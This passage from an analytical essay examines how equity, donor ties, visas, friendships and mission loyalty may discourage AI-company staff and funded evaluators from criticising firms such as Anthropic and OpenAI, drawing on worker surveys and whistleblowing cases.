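Spending that much well would be difficult. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Outside groups also have to compete with AI companies for staff, so the boom that enriches potential donors raises the cost of the expertise they might want to fund. Anthropic was offering senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any shares, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion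 IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Five people at $400,000 each would cost a non-profit $2 million a year.

### Whether the money comes with interests attached

An organisation that depends on wealth from an AI company may hesitate to criticise that company. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $5 million a year, $2 million of it from Anthropic employees who still own shares. If it publishes a damaging report on Anthropic, those donors may lose money on their shares and stop giving. The evaluator's director could foresee this and choose a different subject without any donor making a threat. Outsiders would see no sign of the donors' influence because the report would never be written.

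The founders' pledges could have the same effect on a larger scale. A charity that hopes for part of $112 billion has reason to soften its criticism of the founders while they can still change their minds.

Charities also gain a financial interest in the share price. Canelakes calculates that the estimated value of the staff pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund fell by $12 billion when Anthropic's stock slipped from about $95 to $87.64 within days of the listing. A group expecting a grant from those shares is in a similar position to an employee whose shares are locked up.

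A company is least likely to fund criticism of itself with money it controls directly. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the Public Benefit Fund as wholly owned by the company, and rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Separately, the company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic presented that donation as a way to draw attention to the policy debate, in which the company favours tighter controls on chip exports. The gift supports a group that agrees with Anthropic, perhaps sincerely, and does not help people who want to investigate the company.

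When Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that the company had offered to support his future work, including with funding. He said he had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

Researchers who leave an AI company may still have a financial interest in AI. After OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, he founded an investment fund called Situational Awareness, which managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. It mainly bought shares in companies likely to profit from AI. He no longer needed OpenAI's goodwill, but the fund gave him a new reason to want investors to share his view that AI would advance quickly.

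### Distance between donors and recipients

Donors can loosen these ties. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. This removes their private gain, but their philanthropy still has a financial interest in Anthropic because the non-profit will have more to give away if the company prospers.

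Recipients can protect themselves by having several donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The movement had lost a leading backer when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed and he went to prison for fraud. An evaluator with five equal donors could probably survive if one took offence and withdrew, because it would lose only a fifth of its income.

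But several donors may share one source of wealth. If an evaluator received money from Tallinn, Coefficient Giving and a group of Anthropic employees, all three would have links to Anthropic. A fall in the company's share price could reduce giving from all of them, and a report that angered one might anger the others. Donors who made their money outside AI would protect the evaluator better.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, goes well beyond criticism and campaigns for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic has not stopped the institute from advocating a policy that would devastate the company's business. However, Tallinn himself signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so he may have wanted the institute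 to argue for a halt. A donor more concerned about returns might react differently.

There is no record of a group that relied on gifts from one company's employees and then attacked that company. Until Anthropic employees' shares unlock, few groups will receive enough money from those employees to test whether it could happen.

Employees who pay for such criticism can usually do so anonymously through a donor-advised fund, which gives them an advantage over those who voice it themselves. A researcher with $3 million in unvested shares could support an investigation of her own employer, keep her job and let her shares vest. But readers would not know who had paid for the investigation, which would matter if the money came from staff at a rival company.

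## Ties other than money: colleagues, mission and career

A researcher with $10 million in cash, no unvested shares and no contract that stops her from criticising her employer would lose little money by speaking out. But she could still lose her friends at work, her access to the company's models and, if she is on a work visa, her right to stay in the country. If losses like these keep researchers quiet, letting them sell their shares will not produce many more dissenters.

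### Surveys of staff who kept quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Of those who stayed quiet, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40% that they would lose equity, so most did not give equity as a reason.

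These figures need caution. It is unclear how many people answered, how the agency found them, or how many worked at companies that build the most advanced models. The question covers minor disputes about accuracy as well as fears of catastrophe. It is also limited to people who stayed silent because speaking up felt professionally risky, so it would miss those who said nothing because they liked their colleagues or thought nobody would listen.

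The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based non-profit, has surveyed staff at the leading AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. All respondents doubted that the government would understand or act on a report. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have.

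Savings would not solve most of these problems. A rich researcher can hire a lawyer, but her money may not help her tell whether a strange test result is dangerous. However, Koch did not say how many people answered the survey. AIWI sent it through its own network and also invited responses publicly, so nobody can calculate a response rate, and people who were already worried were probably more likely to reply.

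AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University. It is open to any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI, and includes trivia that only insiders should know, to filter out impostors. AIWI lists barriers to speaking up among the survey's topics, but not how much equity people own. Without that information, the survey could show how often staff name money as a barrier, but not whether those with more equity are less likely to speak up.

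Larger surveys cover workers in general. *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American research group, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel, but gives no response rate. In the median country, 65% had seen something in the past year that they considered a violation of the law or their employer's standards. Of those, 72% reported it, and 46% of those who reported said they had suffered retaliation. In a company of 1,000 people, that would mean about 650 witnesses, 468 who reported and 215 who said they had suffered retaliation.

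Those employees seem much more outspoken than the AI workers in the Movchan survey, but the two results are compatible because someone can report one problem and keep quiet about another. ECI also asked about broken rules, and a researcher who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous to release may find it harder to say what she is reporting.

For its *2023 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2023), the law firm White & Case asked companies why their employees hesitated to use reporting channels. Fear of retaliation was cited by 55%, and concern that nothing would be done by 50%. At companies with revenues above $50 billion, the figures were 75% and 63%. These are employers' impressions of their staff, but they suggest that many people keep quiet partly because they expect to achieve nothing.

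### Access, visas and future employers

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective. OpenAI dismissed him from the programme after he took these concerns to its board. Labenz said that he "had it relatively easy" because his income did not depend on OpenAI and he had no equity at stake. His case fits the handcuffs claim, but he still lost access to the model.

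A safety researcher may value that access more than her salary. With $10 million she could rent enough computing power for many experiments on published models, but she could not train a leading model or study a company's unreleased one. The employees who spoke to Mills worried most about unreleased models. A researcher could also lose access without losing her job. Labenz mentioned a former OpenAI employee who often could not tell the person sitting next to him what he was working on. At a company that secretive, managers could move a critic to a less sensitive project, and she would soon know little more than an outsider.

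Immigration rules add a risk that money cannot remove. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21, and found that personal insecurity limited what engineers did about their ethical concerns. Widder told Vice that some had mortgages, children, relatives who needed health insurance, or a visa that depended on the job. A researcher with $10 million could pay for the first three but would still need the job to keep the visa.

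Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which an employer must sponsor. If the company dismisses them, they have 60 days to find a new sponsor and may lose their chance of permanent residence, according to the Tech Workers Coalition (2025). The coalition calls finding a job in that time "close to impossible" after years of layoffs. It is probably easier for an AI researcher whom several companies want to hire, but it may be that hard for one who has just denounced all of those companies, although a university might still sponsor her.

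Even people with no shares worry about their reputation with employers. One person who had applied to Anthropic insisted on anonymity when describing the interview to Axios, for fear of hurting their job prospects. Yet public criticism has not always ended careers in AI, at least when the target was a competitor. Jan Leike and Todor Markov both criticised OpenAI and worked at Anthropic.

### Friends, housemates and the fear of seeming disloyal

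Among people who worry about AI, work and private life have long overlapped. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) discloses that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now his wife and Anthropic's president.

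Researchers must find it hard to publicly denounce a company that their housemates help run. But friendship can also make leaving easier, if the friends leave too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company together, so each of them kept several trusted colleagues.

Some staff worry about seeming disloyal before they have made any complaint. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. These might include fewer invitations to meetings or a duller project. A rich researcher would lose almost no money as a result, and she would struggle to prove in court that they were retaliation.

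Engineers outside the leading AI companies describe something similar. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. She said they worked in organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally". They could readily identify ethical problems but often lacked the authority or support to fix them.

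According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Koch says an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. He declined to name the company.

### When colleagues own shares too

Money may strengthen these social ties, because a warning that lowers the share price costs everyone at the company money. Suppose a researcher with $2 million in vested Anthropic shares gave a warning that cut the price by 1% from the $83 offer price. She would lose $20,000. The staff's awards would lose about $2.3 billion in total, or an average of almost $440,000 per employee. Even colleagues who agreed with her might resent her for the loss.

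That resentment would depend on whether people thought she had lowered the share price, and there is little sign that warnings lower it. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 115 million views in September 2026, and two months later Anthropic listed at a higher valuation than investors had given it in May. The price might have been higher still without his post, but his former colleagues would have little reason to say he had ruined them financially.

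Google DeepMind's staff own shares in Google's parent company, which has many other businesses, so a warning about DeepMind would probably have little effect on their wealth. If colleagues turn hostile to critics because criticism threatens their wealth, critics inside DeepMind should meet less hostility than critics inside Anthropic, and hostility at Anthropic should ease as its staff sell their shares. Nobody seems to have measured this.

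DeepMind's staff can also sell their shares as soon as they vest, but this has not made all of them feel free to speak. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reports growing frustration in DeepMind's London office with legally binding limits on what employees may say publicly.

### Staying to have influence

A researcher may also stay because she thinks she can do more good inside the company. She may believe that somebody will build advanced AI whether or not she helps, and that if careful people resign, less careful people will make the decisions.

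Open Philanthropy made a version of this argument for its 2017 grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. It expected the leading AI research companies to be essential to safety work, and thought close involvement with one of them was among the most effective things it could do. It owned no equity in OpenAI, so hope of a financial return does not explain the decision. The friendships it disclosed might have made the argument more appealing, but they could also have given Karnofsky better information about the company.

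Critics say this reasoning is too convenient, since it lets people keep their jobs, friends and shares while believing they are making a sacrifice. It can also justify staying however dangerous the company becomes, because people can always imagine a worse replacement. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, telling Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead.

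There is some evidence for each side. In autumn 2026 OpenAI delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Staff presumably found the problems and persuaded the company's leaders to act. But around the same time David Robinson, who had worked on safety there, published an essay criticising OpenAI's culture and calling for safety measures like those of the nuclear industry.

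OpenAI's exit agreements better support the case for speaking out. Some staff already knew about the threat to vested equity, but the company dropped it only after Kelsey Piper wrote about it. Formal power inside the company did not guarantee influence either. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days.

Open Philanthropy said in advance how it would judge the partnership, which makes self-deception less likely. It would ask whether its involvement had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" and whether it was helping the company become a positive force for safety. A researcher could do the same by writing down which decisions she expects to change and the date by which she will leave if she has changed none of them. If she keeps postponing that date, she is probably rationalising.

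The timing of departures could also help show why people stay. Those who stay for influence should remain after their shares vest and they have sold them, but leave if the company moves them to a job where nobody consults them. If researchers mostly leave just after a vesting date, as option holders did in the study by Gong and colleagues, money was probably a large part of why they stayed. Someone who remains after selling everything might simply enjoy the work, so it would also be useful to know whether she ever objected to anything and what happened when she did.

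Companies could supply some of that evidence. AIWI has asked them to publish how many internal reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many people complain of retaliation. When AIWI began the campaign in 2025, only one of six companies, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy.

### Anthropic's question about a worthless share

Anthropic tries to find out whether job candidates care more about its mission than its share price. In August 2026 Axios reported that every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero.

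A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them, which may be why other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the more specific question was not part of the process in their time, but posts on Blind, an anonymous website for discussing workplaces, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025.

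One candidate wrote on Blind that they told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Almost anyone would be unhappy to lose millions of dollars, so this candidate may have been more honest than those who claimed not to mind.

Candidates give up nothing by saying they would accept the loss, and many can guess that the company wants to hear it. Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates would truly accept the loss. If ten of the other 50 honestly say they would not, and Anthropic rejects them for that answer, the share of sincere candidates in the pool rises only from 50% to 56%.

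A candidate's interview answer may also go out of date. She has no Anthropic shares to lose then, but four years later she might have several million dollars' worth. Employees who have irrevocably given away a large part of their shares provide better evidence of how they feel about money.

Even a sincere answer is weak evidence of whether a researcher would dissent, because in the question, the company's leaders have already decided to stop. She could accept that decision and be just as obedient if the leaders decided to go ahead with something she thought was dangerous. To learn whether she would object, the interviewer would have to ask what she would do if she thought Anthropic should stop and its leaders disagreed.
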